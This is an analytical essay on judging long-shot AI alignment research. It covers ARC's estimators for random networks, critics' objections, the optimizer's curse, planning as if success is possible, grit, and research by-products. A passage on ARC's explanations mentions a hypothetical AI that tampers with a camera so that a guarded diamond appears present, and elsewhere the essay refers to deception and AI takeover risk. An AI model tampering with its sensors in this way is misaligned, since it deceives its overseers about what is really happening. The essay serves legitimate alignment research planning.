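ARC's clearest success so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The task was to estimate the average output, over random inputs, of an MLP with random weights.

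The usual method, sampling, runs N random inputs through the network and averages the outputs. The mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N, so reducing it a hundredfold takes a hundred times as much computing.

ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer's values in turn, without running any inputs through the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

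In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues expect them to beat sampling again in wider networks.

The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much compute would almost never produce even one such event.

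These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't seriously tried to optimize it. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, which worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder inductive step. In a random network, the low-order cumulants hold most of the information, but training can make particular high-order ones important, and the estimator would need advice about which to track. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the layer after it is trained, but it hadn't fully solved even that case. ARC has since announced a contest,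 with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimators for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

These results are useful progress but limited evidence for the whole plan, because a good team could well have got them even if the rest of the plan was hopeless. Suppose someone gave the plan a 5% chance beforehand, and thought ARC had a 90% chance of beating sampling on random networks if the plan was sound and a 50% chance if it wasn't. ARC's success would raise their 5% to about 9%. Explaining a varied set of trained networks would be stronger evidence. If they thought ARC had a 50% chance of doing that if the plan was sound and only a 5% chance if it wasn't, that success alone would raise 5% to about 34%.

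### What ARC still lacks

In an overview on ARC's website, one of its researchers, speaking only for himself, listed five ingredients of the plan.

| Ingredient | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Estimators that at least match sampling | Working for random MLPs and some other random problems |
| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
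| A way to handle real-world inputs | Very little concrete work so far, but a series of definite questions |
| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward | Very little recent work, and no tests possible for years |
| A way to detect good-looking outputs that arise for the wrong reasons (optional) | Apparently nobody at ARC can spell out how it would work |

Christiano's most ambitious goals correspond roughly to the first three. If the first has a 90% chance of fully succeeding, the second and third would each need about a one-in-three chance, given success in the earlier ones, for the chance of all three succeeding to reach 10%. That is a lot to expect of tools that lack a single good example, although the researcher thinks the problem of real-world inputs has become much more manageable in recent months.

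The fourth ingredient affects how much success would be worth. An excellent estimator of the wrong quantity wouldn't remove half the takeover risk. One reader told Christiano that no amount of knowledge about a network's computation can settle what people want from it. Another asked how ARC's method would preserve the meaning people intend, and Christiano answered that ARC is starting with things that have precise definitions. He has some ideas for harder ones, such as whether a diamond is really in a vault or only appears on the camera, but "far from a complete story".

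### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. He reported that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it roughly 0%.

He doubted the first bet, though he found it at least somewhat plausible. One awkward case is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that square tables of 1s and −1s with a certain balance between their rows exist in every size that is a multiple of four. Nearly all mathematicians expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the explanation.

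Matolcsi worried most about what he called *empirical regularities*. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. An explanation of the model has to accept some facts like this without explaining them. But if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a fact about the training data, it is useless for safety. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts an explanation should accept.

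He also feared that the search for explanations would waste effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A program searching for the best explanation of the model's behaviour might then exhaust its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it found any deception.

Another problem is that people often explain events by someone's goals. For example, they might say there is food in the shop because the staff want to stock it and are good at their jobs. If ARC's explanations could work like this, "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" would explain the picture equally well whether the AI was guarding the diamond or tampering with the camera. There is also a practical danger that a company might only be willing to retrain a model it built years earlier, while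 ARC wants to watch training from the start.

An ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi that the best case for the work was an intermediate goal, a mathematical framework for these explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of networks would be. This defence is sensible in expected-value terms. If ARC's work raised the chance of an intermediate result by 10 percentage points, and that result removed a twentieth of a 20% risk, the work would reduce the risk by another 0.1 percentage points.

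Matolcsi answered that the intermediate goal also has to deal with empirical regularities. The researcher came to agree that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still preferred to build the explanations first, since that would make the problem of empirical regularities more concrete. The intermediate goal is therefore easier than the full plan, but most of its value depends on solving that same problem.

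Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. For example, its methods should predict how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen, and more accurately than playing out games would. Only facts about the outside world can go unexplained, preferably simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of a model, while "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer any typical question about the network, rather than dividing a limited budget between things to explain as it had planned.

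These answers deal with some of the confusion that Matolcsi described, but they don't make the plan much more likely to work. Christiano said that they make the plan look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to the earlier steps. Their main advantage is that ARC should find out sooner if it is wrong. Matolcsi had already said that he would change his mind if a single method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

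Most of Matolcsi's objections are that ARC has no idea how to do something, not that it can't be done. Such ignorance doesn't usually justify putting the chance of success at zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ARC has spent 50 researcher-years, can spend another 50 before its deadline, and thinks the problem might need anything up to 100,000. By the formula for unknown difficulty, its chance of success is ln 2/ln 2,000, or about 9%, if the goal is possible at all. But the formula doesn't apply when researchers can see that no breakthrough is near, and Matolcsi believed he could see this from the inside. He and Christiano disagree mainly about how far to trust that kind of judgement.

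### Invented precision

A figure like 19.6% would require measuring takeover risk to a tenth of a point, which nobody can do, and no later event could show whether ARC had changed the risk by 0.4 points. The values in the table of varied inputs range from 0.01 to 2.5, a 250-fold difference, and none of its rows is absurd.

Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the uncertainty, though. Christiano still had to choose between ARC and his other options, and anyone making such a choice relies on some view of the odds. When the numbers are written down, a critic can see that the case depends on ARC adding about 4 percentage points to the chance of success, and can dispute that figure.

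Rough numbers are good enough if the decision is the same across the plausible range. If ARC's staff could achieve only 0.005 points elsewhere, ARC would be the better choice in every row of the table. If they could achieve 0.2 points, it would be the better choice in the first row but not the second. The estimate then couldn't settle the question, and a small test would be more useful than more guessing.

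An outsider who can't tell whether Christiano or Matolcsi is right can give some weight to both. Weighting 10% and 0% equally produces 5%, which halves the expected benefit. Giving Matolcsi four times as much weight as Christiano produces 2%, which cuts the benefit to a fifth. Doubt about the estimate reduces the expected benefit in proportion, but only very strong doubt makes it negligible.

### The optimizer's curse

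When people use such estimates to choose a project, they tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose a funder compares ten projects that are in fact equally good and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that estimate will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error, on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

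Suppose each of the ten projects would actually reduce takeover risk by 0.1 points, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2. The best-looking one will appear to reduce it by about 0.4 points, which happens to be Christiano's figure for ARC. If the errors instead multiply the true value, with a standard deviation of a factor of three, the best-looking of ten equal projects will look about five times as good as it is.

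The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of similar projects, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. If the projects' true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate e has an error of standard deviation σ, the corrected value is:

m + (e − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Suppose m and τ are both 0.1. A speculative project has an estimate of 0.4 with an error of 0.2, and an established one has an estimate of 0.2 with an error of 0.05. The corrected values are 0.16 and 0.18, so the funder should choose the established project even though the speculative one's original estimate was twice as high.

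The correction matters for ARC's plan because Christiano picked the plan over many alternatives and considers it the most promising single backup. He doesn't say whether his figures already allow for the curse. Self-selection has a similar effect on the staff's estimates. People who think the plan has a good chance are more likely to join ARC and stay, and people who lose faith in it leave, as Matolcsi did. The staff's usual estimate of 10–20% was therefore probably higher than that of equally well-informed people who hadn't chosen to work there.

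The correction also depends on guesses, especially about m and τ. Someone who believes that a few safety projects are hundreds of times better than the rest should use a distribution with a long upper tail, and would then correct a high estimate much less.

### Tiny probabilities

Expected-value reasoning seems to go wrong when probabilities are extremely small. In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the victim gives the promise even a tiny probability of being true, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

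One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, a risk such a man doesn't worry about. Another is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, so that the stranger can't keep raising the offer.

Neither response defeats Christiano's argument. A 10% chance is a thousand times Buffon's threshold, and people accept similar odds when they start companies or test new drugs. Even the 0.4-point reduction in takeover risk gives a 1 in 250 chance of making the difference. The mugger's offer works only because the reward can grow without limit, but ARC's case would still hold if the stakes were limited to people now alive. If a takeover killed all of them, about 8 billion people, a 0.4-point reduction in risk would save 32 million lives on average.

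Thresholds cause trouble when people apply them to each person's contribution. If 100 people share the credit for ARC's work equally, each has a 1 in 25,000 chance of making the difference, which is below Buffon's limit. If they all ignored chances that small, nobody would do the work, even though together they have a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A threshold would have to apply to the whole project, but it is often unclear where one project ends and the next begins.

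Matolcsi mentioned the mugging when he explained his estimate. He was nervous about saying roughly 0%, but felt that any higher number would have obliged him to work at ARC because the stakes are so large. He could have given a higher number and still worked elsewhere, as long as he thought the same people could do more good in another job. If he had put the chance of success at 0.1% and kept everything else in Christiano's calculation in proportion, ARC's work would have reduced takeover risk by 0.004 percentage points.

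## Planning as if the goal can be reached

ARC's staff have chosen a plan that will probably fail, and they still have to decide how to carry it out. Common advice, called *conditioning on success*, is to make such decisions as if the goal were reachable. Work can change the outcome only if the goal is reachable, so people should plan for that case and ignore the others.

Suppose a goal has a 10% chance of being reachable. If it is, plan A has a 30% chance of reaching it and plan B has a 20% chance. Both plans fail if it isn't, so plan A's overall chance of success is 3% and plan B's is 2%. Plan A would be better by the same ratio if the goal had a 1% or a 90% chance of being reachable, so a team choosing between the plans doesn't need to know how likely the goal is to be reachable.

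A team does need to estimate the chance that its goal can be reached when deciding whether to work on that goal or a different one. Planning as if the goal can be reached also fails as a way to compare plans if they differ in value when the goal is unreachable. Suppose success is worth 100, plan A has a 3% chance of success, and plan B has a 2% chance but also produces a tool worth 2 whatever happens. Plan A is then worth 3 and plan B is worth 4.

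### Playing to your outs

Card players call this kind of planning "playing to your outs". In the game Magic: The Gathering, an *out* is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind usually loses anyway if she only tries to limit the damage. Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, advises working out which draws could still win the game and planning for one of them, even if it is unlikely. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one particular card out of the 20 left in her deck, and she needs all her resources to play it. She has a 5% chance if she saves them and no chance if she spends them on defence.

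On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that humanity was so unlikely to survive advanced AI that people should aim to help it "die with dignity". Readers could take this as an April Fools' joke, but Jeffrey Ladish, who works on risks from AI, had heard him say nearly all of it on other days. Ladish wrote a reply. He thought his own slogan and Yudkowsky's recommended the same strategy, but he objected to the mood of Yudkowsky's. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

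Ladish acknowledged that alignment researchers can't just wait for the right card. He said that playing to outs might mean spending most of their time looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment strategies, finding talented researchers, or working on policies that would give everyone more time.

### One assumption after another

Yudkowsky had already considered this way of planning and rejected one version of it, in which someone defends a clever scheme by saying that if the objections to it are right, everyone will die anyway, so it makes sense to assume they are wrong. His most basic reply was that humanity is unlikely to survive that way. He thought that if it survives, it will be because something unexpected goes right and people who have stayed realistic can use it. He added that in practice people go on to assume away other unwelcome facts for the same reason, and are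 soon planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. He wrote that if expected value ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once, and that people who reason like this usually don't keep count of how many such assumptions they have made.

Suppose one research direction has a 5% chance of success regardless of circumstances. Another has a 30% chance, but only if three assumptions all hold, and each has a 40% chance of being true. The second direction's overall chance is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 1.9%, so the first is better.

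| Assumptions needed (each 40% likely) | Overall chance of the second direction |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One | 12% |
| Two | 4.8% |
| Three | 1.9% |
| Four | 0.8% |

With these numbers, the second direction is clearly better if it needs one assumption and slightly worse if it needs two. A researcher who has stopped counting assumptions will still think it has a 30% chance.

The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which they may not be. Suppose the first has a 40% chance of being true, the second has an 80% chance if the first is true, and the third has a 90% chance if both are true. The chance that all three are true is then 29%, and the direction's overall chance is 8.6%, which is higher than 5%. A researcher should therefore estimate the chance of each assumption as if the earlier ones were true.

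Ladish agreed that people shouldn't rely on what Yudkowsky called comfortable improbabilities, but he made an exception for things that have to go right in any successful plan. The exception is sound, because if no plan can work unless governments cooperate, researchers lose nothing by assuming that they will. But if cooperation only makes one researcher's favourite plan easier, assuming it means giving up on cases where governments don't cooperate and a different plan could succeed. So before relying on an assumption, a researcher should ask whether anything else could work if it were false.

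Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, applied the objection to the whole field in 2022, after MIRI gave up its main programme. He thought that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that the first very powerful AI systems would be safe by default. He wanted more research that would help a lot in the world MIRI expected, even though it looked unlikely to succeed, and less research that looked somewhat likelier to succeed but wouldn't help there.

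Bensinger's preference follows only if MIRI was right about which world to expect. Someone who thought the field's assumptions had a 60% chance of all being true would prefer the second direction, because they would give it an 18% overall chance of success. Bensinger wanted at least some effort to go into both kinds of research.

Yudkowsky also wrote that in a new and complicated field like this one, a plan that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working has a 0% chance in real life, because so many unforeseen things go wrong. Taken literally, this would also rule out the 5% direction and leave nothing to choose between. It is more useful as a warning, like the optimizer's curse, that first estimates are too high and need a large correction before anyone compares them. The comparison also has to use overall chances. Christiano's figure of about 10% for ARC already includes the chance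 that both of ARC's bets are right, so a funder shouldn't multiply it by those chances again.

### Outs that nobody has noticed

A researcher can't list her outs the way a Magic player can, and a reader who commented on Ladish's post considered this the greatest danger of the comparison. People may be wrong that something is an out, and they may know of only a small share of the outs that exist. A desperate plan can look reasonable to someone who believes there is no other way to win. That belief can do harm even if nobody states it, since people only have to fail to ask what else might work.

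Suppose a group knows of one route to success, which has a 2% chance of working, and routes it hasn't thought of add another 6%, for a total of 8%. A reckless plan would double the known route's chance to 4%, but would also antagonize so many people that the combined chance of the other routes fell to 3%. The group would think it had doubled its chance of success, but the total would have fallen from 8% to 7%.

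The same reader pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspires a few reckless people could do more harm than good. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He thought the bigger problem was that people weren't trying to make good plans at all. He didn't know of any outs himself, and was working on things that an out might require.

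Another reader noted that one of a losing player's outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than she expects. In that case she should play generally sound moves instead of staking everything on one card. This fits Yudkowsky's view that if luck comes, it probably won't be the particular luck someone has bet on.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that success might require much less than pessimists believed. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem stopped growing and had no surprising new ideas. Aligning AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy, or developers might manage it with existing methods, such as training some AI systems to find faults in others. Well-behaved systems could then outnumber dangerous ones and help contain them. He compared the likely safety measures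 to a bed net that has large holes but can still prevent malaria.

Karnofsky listed three common arguments that this picture was hopeless:

- AI might become far more capable than its supervisors too quickly.
- Systems might not reach human ability without also acquiring dangerous aims.
- A few dangerous systems might cause a catastrophe even if they were greatly outnumbered.

He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. Suppose each has a 40% chance and they are independent. If any one of them is enough to cause disaster, the chance of avoiding it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%. If disaster requires all three, the chance of avoiding it is 94%. A pessimist or an optimist can make the outcome they doubt look unlikely by listing everything it requires. Such a list is weak evidence until someone shows that its items are necessary.

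Part of Karnofsky's case is out of date. He was somewhat reassured that developers trained the best models of the time mostly to predict text and used little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. He guessed that this would get worse, and developers now use far more of it. His practical conclusion doesn't depend on that detail. If success can come about in many untidy ways, then research, safety standards, security and good relations with regulators can all improve the odds, and there is less reason to rely entirely on a brilliant idea.

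### Counting progress in log-odds

When the chance of success is close to zero, even doubling it can seem pointless. Yudkowsky therefore proposed measuring each contribution by how much it raises humanity's *log-odds* of survival, and called the units "dignity". The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

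| Change in the chance of success | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1% to 2% | 1.01 | 1 |
| 50% to 51% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1.00 | 16.7 |

Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, because both add one percentage point. This holds even though the first increase is about 18 times as large on a log-odds scale. If success would save 8 billion lives, each increase saves 80 million on average.

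A small step in log-odds changes a probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), so the same step changes it about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. Yudkowsky said he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%, because effort mattered most then. Karnofsky thought the chance was still in that range.

Using log-odds instead of probability makes no difference when a team compares plans with known effects from the same starting point, because the plan that leads to the higher probability also leads to the higher log-odds. When the effects are uncertain, log-odds can favor the wrong plan. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly leave the chance of success at 2%, while a bold one is equally likely to leave it at 0.1% or 10%. The bold plan is better, because its average chance is about 5%. But its average log-odds are −6.6 bits, compared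 with −5.6 for the cautious plan, so a team that maximized expected log-odds would choose the cautious one.

Log-odds are useful when success depends on many contributions whose effects multiply. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and five projects each double the odds. The chance rises to about 2%, 4%, 7%, 14% and then 24%. The first project seems to add one percentage point and the last seems to add ten, although they could have come in any order. In log-odds, each project adds the same amount, one bit. Sharing credit on this basis is fairer and gives people a better reason to take part early.

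The scale may also help people compare plans that all seem to have no chance. A reader of Ladish's post explained that someone who can't tell two tiny probabilities apart may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified, in Yudkowsky's sense. This works only if the plans people judge more dignified are in fact more likely to succeed, and nobody seems to have tested that.

### Whether trying requires belief

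A team that plans on the assumption that it will succeed is preparing for an outcome it doesn't expect. Researchers can pursue an idea without accepting it, but resolving to reach a goal might seem to require more commitment than pursuing an idea does.

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, discusses a smoker who decides to quit. The smoker has read that most people who quit for good need several attempts, often eight to ten, and has no special reason to expect to do better. Two plausible principles then conflict:

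- **Evidentialist Principle:** if we have evidence that something is likely to be false, we shouldn't believe it.
- **Seriousness Condition:** nobody seriously decides to do something without believing that they will do it.

A smoker who follows the first principle has to say something like "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail", which doesn't sound like a real decision. The smoker would also have little reason to move a dinner reservation to the non-smoking section.

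The philosopher Berislav Marušić keeps the Seriousness Condition and rejects the Evidentialist Principle for cases like this. He argues that when it is up to us whether we do something, we settle whether we will do it by deciding, and shouldn't try to predict it. On his view, if it is reasonable for the smoker to decide to quit, the smoker should believe they will succeed, even though their doctor should go by the statistics.

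The philosophers Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, object that people with difficult long-term goals rarely know that success is up to them. Marušić counts an action as up to us if we won't fail as long as we keep trying. A new PhD student can't know that about getting a PhD, because the student may lack the ability or the supervisors may be no help.

The objection is even stronger for research goals. The Greek geometers could never have squared the circle, however hard they tried. Marušić himself says in a 3:AM Magazine interview, *evidence agency and bad faith*, that what is impossible isn't up to us. Researchers who don't know whether their goal is possible therefore don't know whether his argument applies to it. They can resolve to work on a problem for two years, and believe they will, but that doesn't entitle them to believe they will solve it.

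Morton and Paul hold that committing to a goal requires only the belief that success is possible. They discuss *grit*, the capacity to persevere through setbacks, and argue that people often give up because they lose confidence, not because they lack willpower. Someone who dropped every project as soon as another looked more promising would rarely finish anything difficult.

Morton and Paul's solution is the *Evidential Threshold account*. Rational people can differ over how much evidence they need before they change their minds. On this account, someone who has committed to a goal may reasonably require stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before becoming more pessimistic. One disastrous grade might be enough to stop a student from choosing physics, but a student who has already chosen it should need more than one bad exam to quit. The student still takes note of the bad result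 and perhaps changes how they study. If bad results keep coming, their confidence should eventually fall sharply. People who can't afford to fail, such as a student who would lose a scholarship, may need to stay more sensitive to bad news.

Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, replies that making a commitment isn't evidence of anything, so it shouldn't make success look more likely. Morton and Paul avoid the worst of this problem by applying the higher threshold only to new evidence. But Marušić points out that this gives people who think less before committing more room for grit afterwards, because more of the evidence will be new to them. He also asks what the student could tell an impartial observer who wonders why this student should succeed where many others failed, since "because I've committed myself" is a poor answer.

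Marušić thinks freedom explains grit better. He compares a graduate student who keeps trying to publish in a leading journal with a gambler who keeps trying to win a slot-machine jackpot. Even if their odds are similar, persistence seems reasonable only for the student, whose efforts affect the result. A researcher is in both positions, because grit can improve the methods but can't change whether the goal is possible.

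Morton and Paul also consider people who expect to fail but act as if they will succeed. They call this keeping "two sets of books" and compare it to climbing a ladder that one believes is broken. That comparison doesn't fit every case of conditioning on success. The Magic player doesn't have to pretend that her card is likely to come, because her plan is the best one even at the true odds of 5%. Morton and Paul allow in a footnote that acting on an unlikely idea might be rational when the gain from being right is far larger than the loss from being wrong. They set such cases aside because most people with difficult goals have other good options. Christiano, however, defends ARC on the grounds that very few of his other options come close to it.

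A stopping rule can provide much of the protection that Morton and Paul want from a higher threshold, without changing what anyone believes. In the earlier example, work was to stop after about 14 years, and seven years without success lower the chance that the approach is sound from 50% to 33%. A researcher can report that figure and continue, because the plan allowed for it. The rule keeps people from quitting over one bad year or continuing indefinitely.

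Some people would still lose heart if they wrote down an estimate of 33%. Morton and Paul point out that an impartial observer doesn't need protection from despair, so a team could have someone outside it make the regular estimates. Funders should want the observer's estimate too, because a committed researcher who needs more evidence to change their mind will be slow to report bad news.

Researchers can be committed to a project and still honestly give it low odds. Someone can say "I will work on this for the next two years" and "it has a 10% chance of succeeding" without contradiction, since the first is a decision and the second is a forecast. Funders who treat low odds as a sign of weak commitment will encourage applicants to exaggerate, and will then have to base their own decisions on less accurate estimates. Yudkowsky also opposed exaggerating hope to attract resources. He argued that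 if well-meaning people lie about the odds, nobody can rely on what they say, and they will find it harder to work together when a real opportunity comes.

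## By-products and smaller goals

Researchers who admit that their goal has low odds still have to explain why anyone should fund the work. Some argue that the work will produce useful things even if it misses the goal. Others replace the goal with a smaller one that they are more likely to reach. AI safety researchers have done both. But researchers can use by-products to justify continuing a programme that ought to end, or pursue a smaller goal and stop working on the problem they set out to solve.

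### Productive mistakes

In 2022 Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that he wouldn't bet on any existing proposal for aligning AI but still thought the field was making progress. He argued that researchers usually solve big problems by building on ideas that are mostly wrong but contain a piece of the answer, and rarely with one clearly correct idea. He took his title from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Taniyama and Shimura formulated a conjecture that later became the route to a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

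Research can be useful even when it falls short of its aims. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first predicted planetary positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. Computer science grew out of a dispute about the foundations of mathematics, in which the most ambitious programme failed. Shimi reviewed the main alignment programmes of 2022 with this in mind, giving his doubts about each and then what he expected people to keep from it. For example, he disagreed with every solution proposed for one of ARC's problems, but thought the problem had forced people either to solve it or to say why they couldn't.

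Suppose a programme has a 2% chance of solving a problem and a 30% chance of leaving behind an idea that would raise a later programme's chance from 10% to 15%. The expected gain from the idea is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points, which is nearly as much as the programme's own chance of success. There is no gain if there is no time for a later programme. Shimi thought the deadline might be only 5 to 15 years away and concluded that people should look for ways to speed up research.

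A reader who mostly agreed with Shimi raised two difficulties. Many great ideas looked worthless at first, but so did many ideas that really were worthless, and Shimi hadn't said how to tell them apart. His historical examples also came from people who were free to follow an idea wherever it proved useful, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that are useful for alignment. If only one in ten of the ideas in the example above helped with the original problem, they would add 0.15 points instead of 1.5.

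### A maze in which the goal misleads

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that when a goal is ambitious enough, aiming at it makes people less likely to reach it, because the steps that lead there usually don't look like progress. The first electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephony. Someone who wanted a computer in 1900 and funded only devices that resembled one would not have funded vacuum tubes.

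Their best-known evidence is a 2011 experiment with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. A program bred small neural networks to steer the robot. It tested many networks, copied the highest-scoring ones with small random changes, and repeated this over many generations.

Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring networks in a maze. One rewarded a network for ending its run close to the exit. The other, *novelty search*, ignored the exit and rewarded a network for ending far from where others had ended. In the hard maze, some dead ends were close to the exit in a straight line, while the real route first led away from it. In 40 attempts each, scoring by distance to the exit found a way out 3 times and novelty search found one 39 times.

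The networks scored by distance got stuck in dead ends because almost any change that brought the robot back out lowered the score. Novelty search stopped rewarding robots for ending in a dead end once many had finished there, so the search moved on to other places.

The maze was small and closed, so a program that kept looking for new places to stop would eventually run out of places other than the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only a few of its attempts. Research is more like the open maze, because there is no end to the new things a person could study. Lehman and Stanley also chose to measure novelty by the robot's position, which is what matters for getting out. Rewarding new patterns of wheel movement would probably have worked much worse.

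So the experiment is better evidence against a particular kind of score than against having goals. The chess programmers needed a better way to measure progress towards a theory of human thought, and abandoning that goal wouldn't have given them one.

### Paying for the by-products alone

Nearly every programme that employs capable people for years leaves something useful behind, such as software, theorems or trained students. The Greek geometers learned to find the areas of some curved figures while failing to square the circle. If by-products are enough to justify a programme, they justify almost every programme, so a funder can't use them to choose between programmes.

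A funder can test the defence by asking whether the work would be worth funding for its by-products alone. If so, it hardly matters that the main goal will probably fail. If not, the by-products cover only part of the cost, and the chance of reaching the main goal has to cover the rest. Let c be the cost, V the value of success, and b the value of the by-products. The programme is worth funding if its chance of success is at least:

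(c − b)/V

Suppose a research programme costs 10 and success is worth 100. Without by-products, the programme needs a 10% chance of success to break even. By-products worth 4 lower this to 6%, and by-products worth 12 make the programme worthwhile even if success is impossible.

A funder should value a by-product at no more than it would cost to get directly. The Manhattan Project taught engineers a lot about running reactors, but a government that wanted only that knowledge could have built a few reactors for far less money. Most other programmes would also have trained students, so the funder should count only the training beyond what those programmes would have provided. Supporters should name the by-products in advance, because anyone can look back on ten years of work and find something to praise. Lakatos wanted predictions of new facts for the same reason.

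By-products are hard to weigh in exploratory research because nobody can name the most valuable ones beforehand. A funder can still estimate their value from what similar programmes have produced, provided the records include programmes that failed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team replaced its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, which would turn the numbers inside a trained network into a full account of how the network works. This is the most ambitious aim of *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal computation. The team pursued that aim for years, and through much of 2024 it concentrated on a tool called the *sparse autoencoder*. A Google DeepMind progress update from that period listed the team's two main goals as building sparse autoencoders for larger models and studying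 their basic properties.

When a language model processes a word, its activity at each layer is a list of a few thousand numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because the model uses it for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite the list as a combination of a few *features* from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as French text or a question mark.

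Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe the procedure. If x is the original list, the autoencoder first calculates the strength f of every feature in the dictionary, then uses those strengths to build an approximate copy of the list, x̂. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the copy. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of features with nonzero strength, and λ is the penalty for using one more. If λ is 0.1, a feature is worth using only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards from the texts in which each feature is active.

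The two terms conflict, since a copy made from fewer features is usually less accurate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues improved the trade-off by changing how the autoencoder calculates feature strengths. Suppose a feature gives a signal of 5 when its concept is present and 1 when it isn't. The older method either kept the false signal of 1 or subtracted 1 from everything, which turned the true 5 into a 4. Their version sets every signal below a threshold, say 2, to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it removes the 1 and keeps the 5.

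"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" tests a new type of autoencoder on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features. With the same number of active features, JumpReLU autoencoders reproduced the model's activity more accurately than Gated autoencoders and at least as accurately as TopK ones. Human and automated raters found the features of all three types about equally easy to interpret.

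### Scores without a scale

The work was going well by these measures. But in December 2025 the Google DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made significant tactical errors and that better measures would have made its progress much faster. A perfect copy would have been a great achievement but looked unrealistic, and the team couldn't say how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful for anything. There was also no list of a model's true features to compare the results with.

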